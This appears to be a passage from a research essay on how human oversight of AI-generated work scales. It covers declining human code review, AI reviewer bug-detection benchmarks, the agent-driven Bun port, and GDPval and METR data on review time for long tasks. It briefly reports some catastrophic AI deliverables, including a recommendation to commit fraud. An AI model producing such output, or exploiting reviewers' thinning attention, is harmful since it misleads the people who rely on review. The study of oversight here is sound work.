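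He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes were generally busier afterwards, but their bug fixes did not increase disproportionately compared with their new features. These measures are coarse. For about 45 percent of all pull requests, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, whether or not it was related, so a modest rise in defects would be hard to detect. Fixes by colleagues aren't counted. Counting reverts also misses some defects, because someone who discovered that payments were waiting eight hours for a retry would probably correct the number in one line instead of reverting the whole change.

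### Which comparisons are causal

He and colleagues make their strongest causal claim about output. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's pull requests before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This gives a causal effect if, without AI, the adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. The adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports that assumption.

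By this method, the number of pull requests per developer rose by about 12 percent on adoption and reached about 1.5 times the earlier level as use accumulated. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates that treat it as a single step range from about 14 to 42 percent depending on the statistical method, and one of the more conservative methods gives a result that chance could explain.

The same design shows that AI probably makes pull requests larger, but by less than the raw medians suggest. The average pull request grew by about a third after a developer adopted AI. After controlling for company-wide changes in each month, the growth was about 12 percent and only borderline significant.

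The comparisons between AI-labelled and other pull requests are correlational. Developers may give AI the safer tasks, which would make its code look better, or tasks that are complex in ways line counts miss, which would make its reviews look slower. Late in the period, the company began to allow some changes with AI review and automatic approval. That shortened many waits, so the 20 percent figure may be too low.

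The fall in human review is a company-wide trend with no comparison group, but growing volume is a plausible cause because the company's human reviewers never got faster. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered in 2026 because fewer pull requests received such comments.

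The company also had unusually favourable conditions for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, so its reviewers may have had more code to review than those at a typical firm.

### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Several studies of public projects use AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests by five coding agents. Because these studies share so much data, they don't independently confirm one another.

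Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict which of 33,707 agent pull requests would take the most effort to review, using only what a reviewer can see when the pull request opens. They define effort as the number of reviews and comments, including automated ones, and its correlation with size was about 0.6. The correlation between size and time to merge for human changes was much weaker, at 0.26, but it is based on elapsed time rather than a count of reviews and comments. A reviewer who reads 300 lines for an hour and approves them without comment adds one to the effort score, while one who leaves ten one-word notes in five minutes adds at least ten.

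Size predicted review effort less reliably than that correlation suggests. Dao and colleagues scored each model by how often it ranked a high-effort pull request above one that was not high-effort, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model using size alone scored 0.93 on later pull requests but only 0.65 on repositories it had not seen before, so the link between size and comments depends heavily on the project. A model that also used file types and other features scored 0.83 on the unseen repositories.

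In the same data, 28.3 percent of the pull requests merged within a minute of opening. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote about 98 percent of these, judging by the published rates for each agent. The median one had 68 changed lines, which would take about 20 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. Anyone who read those lines properly must have done so before the pull request was opened, perhaps inside the tool that wrote them, but the data don't show how many people did.

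Larger agent changes are also less likely to be accepted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests, with the highest rate for documentation (84 percent) and low rates for bug fixes (64 percent) and performance work (55 percent). Destefanis and colleagues (2026) tested whether each increase in size brings a further change in the outcome (a dose-response relation). According to Farrag's summary, they found that for every agent, larger changes were less likely to merge and met more friction during review. Farrag doesn't specify whether friction means comments, rounds of revision or delay. Task type may explain part of this relation, since a new feature usually takes more lines than a documentation fix and gives reviewers more to object to.

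Review depends heavily on who opens the pull request. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) separated pull requests an agent opened under its own account from those a person opened with an agent's help, and compared both with human-only work in the same projects. The table covers merged pull requests.

| | Agent's own account | Person with an agent | Person only |
|---|---|---|---|
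| No review or comment from another person | 2% | 79% | 20% |
| Average comments | 3.3 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Average days to close | 2.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 1.8 to 3.7 |

The ranges cover contributors who had previously written different amounts of the project's code. Gao and colleagues suggest that people used agents mainly for easy tasks, which would explain the light review, but they did not test this or break the figures down by size. Some projects may also have treated the person who prompted the agent as its reviewer. This is reasonable if that person reads the code, but GitHub does not record whether they did.

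There is some evidence that merged agent code is no worse than merged human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by humans, all from Python projects. The agent changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. But the sample leaves out changes that reviewers rejected, and the agents mostly handled repetitive, well-structured tasks, so the result doesn't show what would happen if reviewers stopped filtering changes or agents took on harder work.

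Larger agent changes also create work outside review. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that they had more merge conflicts, which occur when two people or agents edit the same part of a file. Someone has to resolve each conflict and should then check the combined code again.

### AI research projects

The most recent figures on human attention come from open-source AI projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that AI companies should have to show auditors that their staff understand the code they are responsible for. To show that the problem is real, they compared merged pull requests from 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI use, with those in the three quarters up to June 2026.

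One of the study's two measures of review was the review rate, the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by a person other than the author. It stayed at about 80 percent for pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for those with detected AI use, but that gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The rate was much lower for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, probably with automation. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' pull requests, down from about half in early 2024. Among repositories that were active throughout, the drop was smaller, to about 40 percent.

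The second measure is the number of comments reviewers left on specific lines, per thousand changed lines. By mid-2026 this had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46 percent for the rest. The second group probably includes some AI-written code, because developers can use AI in ways that aren't detected.

Most of this decline in comments per thousand lines may be due to growth in the amount of code. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024, or 2.8 times as much. If total code had grown by that factor and reviewers had written the same number of comments, comments per thousand lines would have fallen to about 35 percent of the earlier level. This estimate is rough because it applies the median contributor's growth to the whole population. But it is consistent with what He and colleagues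 found at one company, where the median reviewer kept writing comments in three reviews a month while the volume tripled.

Some AI researchers have said that they read less code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

"Review effort" and its substitutes mean something different in nearly every one of these studies:

| Study | What it measured | How size enters |
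|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Calendar time, comments, revision rounds, share with a human review | Held constant |
| Dao and colleagues | Number of reviews and comments | Correlation of about 0.6 |
| Destefanis and colleagues | Chance of merging, review friction | Larger changes fared worse |
| Gao and colleagues | Comments, reviews, days to close | No breakdown |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Share with a human review, comments per thousand lines | Only as a denominator |

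None of these measures is time spent reading, so none of them gives a size exponent for review effort.

### What AI reviewers find

At the company with the productivity target, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from a fifth to more than four fifths. Whether that made up for the missing human comments depends on how many defects AI reviewers catch, especially in large changes.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. For each bug, they found the pull request that introduced it and asked an AI reviewer to check that pull request, without saying it contained a bug. The reviewer could search the whole repository as it stood at the time. Three other AI models then judged whether any of the reviewer's comments described the known bug, and their judgments closely matched the researchers'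 on a sample of 40.

The best reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its top five comments for 72 percent of 1,000 open-source changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so for 48 percent five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 80 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64 percent of those that people had discovered only later. These shares can't be compared with a human detection rate because, by definition, human reviewers caught all of the first group and none of the second. The 64 percent does suggest that an AI reviewer is useful as a second reader, though it excludes bugs that nobody has reported yet.

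AI reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in a larger pull request, or in one that mixed more kinds of change, even after allowing for the other features that Yang and colleagues recorded. Bugs that require reasoning about distant code were also harder to catch. People also seem to miss more under these conditions. Scores fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 changes from one large company's private code, partly because more of those bugs could be confirmed only with knowledge of the project.

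The limit of five comments could by itself make the score fall as changes get larger. Suppose a reviewer finds 70 percent of all bugs. In a change with three bugs, it finds about two and reports both. In a change with 20, it finds 14 but can report only five, so if it ranks them at random, the known bug appears in its top five 25 percent of the time. The limit is realistic, because people who read AI comments have limited patience, but it means that a falling score may not reflect weaker detection.

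Spending more on each review helped less than search theory predicts. When Yang and colleagues increased a model's reasoning, its score rose from 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost. Under the exponential detection law, 1.9 times the search effort would be enough for that gain, and 23 times would find nearly every bug. Cost is not the same as search effort, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these reviewers can't recognise some bugs however long they look. A prompt that told the reviewer to explore more improved results by up to 5.8 percent and cost 10 percent more.

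Most of the researchers behind this test work at Microsoft, which sells AI review tools, so independent results are valuable. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), by an independent researcher, tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given only the changed lines, the models raised between 15 and 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. This is far lower than 72 percent, partly because *SWE-PRBench* scores a model against everything the reviewers commented on, including matters of opinion, and gives no credit for finding a real bug that they overlooked.

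Kumar also found that the models did worse when the prompt included more material from outside the change. All eight did better with a 2,000-token prompt that summarised the change than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details such as how the code runs and what the tests cover. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Kumar suggests that the extra material dilutes the models' attention. This may not contradict the Microsoft test, where reviewers needed project knowledge, because those reviewers could look up what they wanted, while Kumar's models received a fixed set of material. Kumar varied the context and not the size of the change, so of these tests only Microsoft's bears directly on size.

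AI can also tell reviewers where to look. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, which sorts a large AI-written change into regions and ranks those that deserve review by severity. A reviewer who trusts the ranking reads a sample chosen by a model instead of at random. The benchmark compares Spotlight's comments with problems that human reviewers had found, so it can't reveal defects that those reviewers missed. Such defects may be most common in the parts of a change that people were least inclined to read.

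AI review comments don't necessarily save human time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and did not finish sooner. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company, where developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average.

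### The Bun port

The most extreme case so far is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimated that a small team would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model that did the translation.

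The pull request added more than a million lines. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read them. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the same person would need six and a half hours to read one minute's output.

Sumner did not try to read it all. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide. Agents also made a table of how long each piece of stored data has to stay in memory. He read both documents himself, tried the method on three of the 1,448 files, and then ran up to 64 agents at a time while he watched their output for problems. Four things took the place of reading the code:

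- Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full translation produced about 1,600 compiler errors, which Claude fixed in about 12 hours. The port still contains code marked "unsafe", where the compiler enforces fewer rules.
- Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks. Its authors had written it in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as well as the Zig one.
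- Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw the change but none of the reasoning behind it, and their instructions told them to assume that it was wrong.
- When the agents made mistakes, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

The AI reviewers caught at least some delocalised defects. In one, the new code called a library to close a connection and then released the memory that the connection used. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the library does not close the connection until a moment later, when that memory is no longer safe to use. A reviewer has to know how the library behaves to see the fault.

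Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number later than the latest official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the first claim. The fact that few users reported noticing the change would be weak evidence of quality, because users don't notice every defect, and nobody outside the company has published a defect count for the port.

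A translation is also unusually easy to check. Every new file had an original that did the same job, so a reviewer knew which two files to compare, and the tests already described the right behaviour. When an agent writes half a million lines for a new product, there is no original to compare against and there are no existing tests. The tests would have to come from the same requirements as the code, and a person would have to decide whether those requirements were right.

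### The reading that nobody did

At the company with the productivity target, the average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month before the announcement and 12,500 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, one reader would have needed 26 hours a month to check one developer's changes before the announcement and 63 hours in April 2026, or about two fifths of a full-time job. The actual time needed is smaller because some of those lines are deletions or generated code, but it would still have more than doubled.

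No one logged the reviewers' hours, but the growing share of changes without a human comment suggests that they did not keep up. So the records of agent-written code mostly show how people ration their attention when there is too much to read. If a team sent every change over 500 lines to an AI reviewer and had people read only the rest, its logs would show human review time falling to zero above 500 lines, but not how long a person would need to find the defects in a 5,000-line change.

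## Review time for AI tasks that take hours

Most studies of review measure the artifact in lines or pages, but METR and OpenAI describe AI tasks by the hours a skilled person would need. Connecting the two requires knowing how output grows with task length. If output size grows as task length to the power p, and review effort grows as size to the power b, then

review effort = constant × (task length)^(p × b)

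Suppose b is 1.3, so review time grows faster than the number of lines. If p is 0.5, output grows more slowly than task hours. The combined exponent is then 0.65, and a task ten times as long takes about 4.5 times as long to review. If p is 1, output grows in proportion to hours, and the review takes about 20 times as long.

### How much an hour of work produces

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, a METR researcher describes an intermediate task of writing a 20- or 30-line script to process a short data file. This takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. If 25 lines take five minutes, the rate is 300 lines an hour.

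Tasks that take people about eight hours are different. In one, someone has scrambled part of a neural network, and the engineer has to work out how and undo it. At 300 lines an hour, eight hours of work would produce 2,400 lines, but most of the time probably goes into finding out what is wrong. If the finished code had 250 lines, output would have grown tenfold while time grew 96-fold, which makes p about 0.5. Rein says the horizon is meant to capture something like the number of actions a task requires, so there is no reason to expect the horizon to track the length of the result.

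Translation is near the other extreme. Sumner thought a small team would need a year for the Bun port. If that team had three people working 2,000 hours each, it would have written the million lines at about 170 an hour. Comparing this with the 25-line script gives a p of about 0.95. For debugging that ends in a one-line fix, p is close to 0.

These are rough guesses from single tasks. METR and OpenAI don't appear to have published line or page counts alongside task times, so p has no measured value.

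Multiplying the exponents also assumes that a line takes equally long to review however much work went into it. But a one-page recommendation may rest on two weeks of analysis, and a reviewer may have to repeat some of that analysis to check whether the recommendation is right. So it is better to compare review hours with task hours directly.

### The GDPval measurement

The main data set on review time for AI tasks that take hours is GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck, and often reference files. The published figures on time come from a subset of 220 tasks.

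These tasks take an expert 404 minutes on average. The experts reported the times, and others in the same occupation checked and corrected them. Reviewing a model's deliverable took an average of 109 minutes, or 27 percent as long. The review time comes from software that logged how long graders took the first time they graded each task.

Patwardhan and colleagues use these averages to estimate how long a task takes with a model's help. H is the expert's time to do the task, R the review time, M the time the model takes, and w the share of the model's deliverables that graders preferred to the expert's. If the expert tries the model once and does the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

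M + R + (1 − w) × H

If the expert tries up to n times before doing it by hand, it is

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)^n) / w + (1 − w)^n × H

As n grows, this approaches (M + R) / w. This is the earlier formula for review time per accepted result, R / p, with the model's own time added. The table shows the speed-ups Patwardhan and colleagues calculated. The last column is 109 minutes divided by the win rate.

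| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Review minutes per winning deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 872 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 375 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 310 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 279 |

GPT-4o slows the expert down because most of its work fails review, and reviewing each attempt takes almost two hours. Under either formula, using a model saves time only if w, the chance that an attempt passes review, is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 28 percent here. Review takes up nearly all of M + R, since GPT-5 needs only about 4.5 minutes per task, so the threshold is roughly the review time divided by the time the expert would need to do the task alone.

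### What the 27 percent does and doesn't measure

Graders read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and wrote down their reasons. Reading several deliverables takes longer than reading one, so 109 minutes may overestimate the time a manager who already knows the task would need to review one. But graders were not looking for defects, and could rank a report lower for ignoring half the request without checking its figures. Someone who had to sign the report might need much longer. Pairs of human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, so one expert's verdict is uncertain even after this much reading.

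The 27 percent also depends on which average one uses for task time. Another summary of the same 220 tasks gives a mean of 9.5 hours instead of 6.7, which would put review at 19 percent.

Lijo argues that the weakest assumption in the speed-up formula is that an expert must redo a failed task from scratch. If every failure were trivial to fix, a GPT-5 task would take 4.5 minutes of the model's time and 109 minutes of review, a speed-up of 3.56. If every failure needed a full redo, the speed-up would be 1.12, so the true figure is between the two. Even an instant, perfect model could not exceed 404/109, or 3.7, if someone reviewed every output this way. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it claimed a speed-up of roughly 100, which counts only the model's own time.

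Ratings collected by Patwardhan and colleagues suggest where in this range the answer lies. They asked other experts to rate the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only the deliverables with those two ratings had to be redone, that would be about 18 percent of all tasks, and the speed-up would be about 2.2. This assumes that reviewers recognise the bad ones, and Lijo points out that GDPval treats review as perfect. The estimate also leaves out the consequences of mistakes that reviewers miss. About 3 percent of the rated failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

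An average review time cannot give the exponent for how review time grows with task length. GDPval tasks take between half an hour and 100 hours. If every review took the average of 109 minutes, reviewing the shortest task would take 3.6 times as long as doing it, and reviewing the longest would take 2 percent as long as doing it. If review always took 27 percent of the task time, it would take 8 minutes for the shortest task and 27 hours for the longest. Both patterns fit the average. OpenAI has the graders' logged times for each task, so it could check which pattern is closer, but the paper breaks down only win rates by task length. Win rates are highest for tasks under two hours and fall steadily after that.

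Estimates of review time for longer tasks depend heavily on the exponent. The table starts from GDPval's averages and shows the review time each exponent would imply for a 40-hour task.

| Exponent for review time against task length | Review time | Share of task time | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.3 hours | 16% | 6.3 |
| 1 | 10.8 hours | 27% | 3.7 |
| 1.3 | 18.4 hours | 46% | 2.2 |

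If the exponent is below 1, people save a larger share of their time by giving AI longer tasks. If it is above 1, review takes up a growing share of the time saved as tasks get longer, even if the model never fails.

### More failures on longer tasks

Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the total review time per accepted result can grow faster than the time per review. The difference depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

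In the simplest model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. The 50 percent time horizon, T50, is then a half-life, meaning that the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by T50. An agent succeeds on a task of length T with probability 2^(−T/T50), so if attempts are independent, it needs an average of 2^(T/T50) of them. That is two attempts at the horizon and four at twice the horizon. If reviewing each attempt takes 27 percent of the task time, the total review time per accepted result is 0.54 of the task time at the horizon and 1.08 at twice the horizon, which is longer than a human would take to do the work.

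In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why he gave up his own model, which assumed a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) had reanalyzed METR's data by fitting a Weibull curve, in which the success rate is 2^(−(T/T50)^k), where T is the task's length and T50 is the length at which the success rate is 50%. The shape k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, and the leading ones were between 0.6 and 0.9. People had a k of about 0.37, which Hamilton takes to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through its first few minutes rarely fail later.

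METR uses a third curve, in which the odds of success fall as a power of task length. When that power is 1, doubling the length halves the odds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, estimates the power at 1.07 for o3, 1.11 for GPT-5, and below 1 for most newer models. The table assumes that each review takes 27 percent of the time a human would need to do the task, and shows review time per accepted result as a multiple of that human time.

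| Task length | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (k = 0.7) | METR's curve (power of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| The horizon | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Twice the horizon | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Four times the horizon | 4.32 | 1.68 | 1.35 |

Review hours per accepted result grow faster than task length in every column, even though the time for each review is proportional to task length. When task length doubles from the horizon to twice the horizon, review hours per accepted result increase by a factor of 4 with a constant failure rate and about 3 with the other two curves, which correspond to exponents of 2 and about 1.6.

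The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for the other seven. The curves differ most for very short and very long tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time, at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts. That matters to a team deciding when it can stop reviewing. It matters less to a team that reviews everything, because for long tasks the curves diverge widely only where the agent fails so often that it is hardly worth using.

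OpenAI's success rates for its own research tasks, 46 percent at two to four hours and 35 percent at four to eight, allow a rough check. If these bands represent tasks of three and six hours, the 46 percent at three hours implies 21 percent at six under a constant failure rate, 28 percent under a Weibull curve with k = 0.7, and 30 percent under METR's curve. The observed 35 percent is higher than all three. At that rate, if each review takes 27 percent of the task time, review time per accepted result grows as about the 1.4 power of task length. However, staff may give agents only the long tasks that look suitable for them, which would make the success rate appear to fall more slowly than it does.

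### Trying the same task again

All these figures assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but the agreement between repeated runs suggests otherwise. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when a model attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts were independent, this would happen in about 60 percent of cases.

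Differences between tasks can also make the failure rate appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of ten hours. At four hours the average success rate is 41 percent. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the success rate would fall to 17 percent at eight hours, but it falls only to 29 percent, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. A Weibull curve fitted to these averages would have a k below 1, although the failure rate within each task never changes. Zhao proves that when the power in METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can always produce that curve.

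Zhao also used the repeated runs to test whether the failure rate falls within a task, and found no evidence that it does. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rate seems to rise. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

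It is more useful for a reviewer to know what to do after an attempt fails. Suppose that, on tasks at its horizon, an agent always succeeds on a third, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Half of all first attempts pass. But two thirds of the failures come from tasks the agent can never do, so a second attempt at a failed task passes only one time in six. Zhao's median estimate for leading models in the newer data implies a similar figure of about 18 percent at the horizon.

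One attempt in six is below the 27 percent needed to make a review worthwhile. The table shows the expected human time at the horizon under three policies, as a share of the time the task takes by hand.

| Policy | Independent attempts | One-in-six chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then by hand | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Two attempts, then by hand | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Retry until one passes | 0.54 | Never finishes a third of the tasks |

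The same problem affects GDPval's formula for repeated tries, which uses an average win rate for all tasks and assumes that a task's win rate stays the same across attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the formula also errs in the opposite direction, because an expert who has seen one failure can write a better prompt and reviews the next attempt faster. Retrying with new instructions is therefore more promising than simply running the agent again.

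### When review takes longer than the work

In one model of agent costs, every attempt gets a full review, which takes a fixed share of the task length, between 10 and 30 percent. The model assumes independent attempts with a k of 0.7. Even if running the agent costs nothing, reviewing the attempts takes longer than the task itself beyond a certain task length. The table gives that length as a multiple of the 50 percent horizon and includes the result for a constant failure rate.

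| Review as a share of task length | Declining failure rate (k = 0.7) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.7 |

At 20 percent, a 40-hour task is worth giving to an agent only if the agent's horizon is at least 12 hours, and a 160-hour task requires a horizon of at least 48 hours.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

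If those figures carried over to ordinary work, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would need two attempts on average to complete a 40-hour task. Reviewing each attempt would take 20 percent of the task's length, for a total of 16 hours. A 160-hour task would need 6.2 attempts and about 200 hours of review.

The horizon may be much shorter on a company's own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. If the horizon were 10 hours instead of 40, a 40-hour task would need 6.2 attempts, and reviewing them would take 50 hours, longer than doing the task by hand.

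Nobody has measured how the review share changes with task length, so the range of 10 to 30 percent is an assumption. GDPval's 27 percent is near the top of that range. The model also simplifies what reviewers do, so it underestimates review time in one case and overestimates it in others.

If reviewers miss some failures, the share of bad results among those they accept grows with task length. Suppose they catch 80 percent of failed attempts and the failure rate is constant over the length of a task. At the horizon, the task length at which half the attempts succeed, a tenth of all attempts are bad but pass review, so 17 percent of accepted results are bad. At twice the horizon, a quarter of attempts are good and 15 percent are bad but pass, so the bad share rises to 38 percent, because reviewers see more bad attempts for every good one. To bring the share back to 17 percent, they would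 have to catch 93 percent of failures. Under the exponential detection law, this takes about 1.7 times as much review per attempt if each failed attempt has one defect to find.

A team that counts only accepted results wouldn't notice this. Its reviewers would pass 40 percent of attempts at twice the horizon instead of 25, so review would seem to take 0.68 of the human time per result instead of 1.08.

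Assuming that every failure gets a full review probably overstates review time, because many bad attempts are easy to reject. A reviewer may need only a few minutes to reject a report that ignores the request or code that fails its tests. If rejecting a failure takes a fifth as long as a full review, review time per accepted result falls from 0.54 to 0.32 of the human time at the horizon, and from 1.08 to 0.43 at twice the horizon. Review hours still grow faster than task length, but with an exponent of 1.4 instead of 2. The saving shrinks if automated tests remove the obvious failures first, because reviewers then see mainly the failures that look correct.

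The most doubtful assumption is that a failed attempt is worthless, since a person can often repair it. Suppose one review is enough, and a repair takes 30 percent of the time an expert needs to do the task alone. With a constant failure rate, each result then takes the expert 42 percent of that time at the horizon and about 50 percent at twice the horizon. The share is at most 57 percent, which is one review plus one repair, so for long tasks the expert's time grows in proportion to task length. Even if a repair means starting again, the share is at most 127 percent, because the expert gives up on the AI after one attempt.

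Retrying therefore makes the time people spend keep growing faster than task length only if the team insists that the agent do the whole task. Otherwise, the time grows faster than task length only over the range where the agent goes from usually succeeding to usually failing. On tasks longer than that, people do most of the work themselves, and the agent's attempt may not be worth reading. Repairs could also take a larger share of the time on longer tasks, since someone who takes over a week's work has to understand it first.

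Checking the work in stages can reduce review time, just as splitting a large change can. If a person reviews a task of twice the horizon after each quarter, and the agent repeats only the quarters that fail, each quarter needs 1.4 attempts on average under a constant failure rate. Total review time falls from 1.08 to 0.38 of the time a person would need to do the task. But this works only if the reviewer can judge each quarter without seeing the next. For example, an agent might spend the first quarter of a market study choosing which customers to count, and leave out everyone who buys through a reseller. The list may look reasonable until the final sales forecast comes out a third too low.
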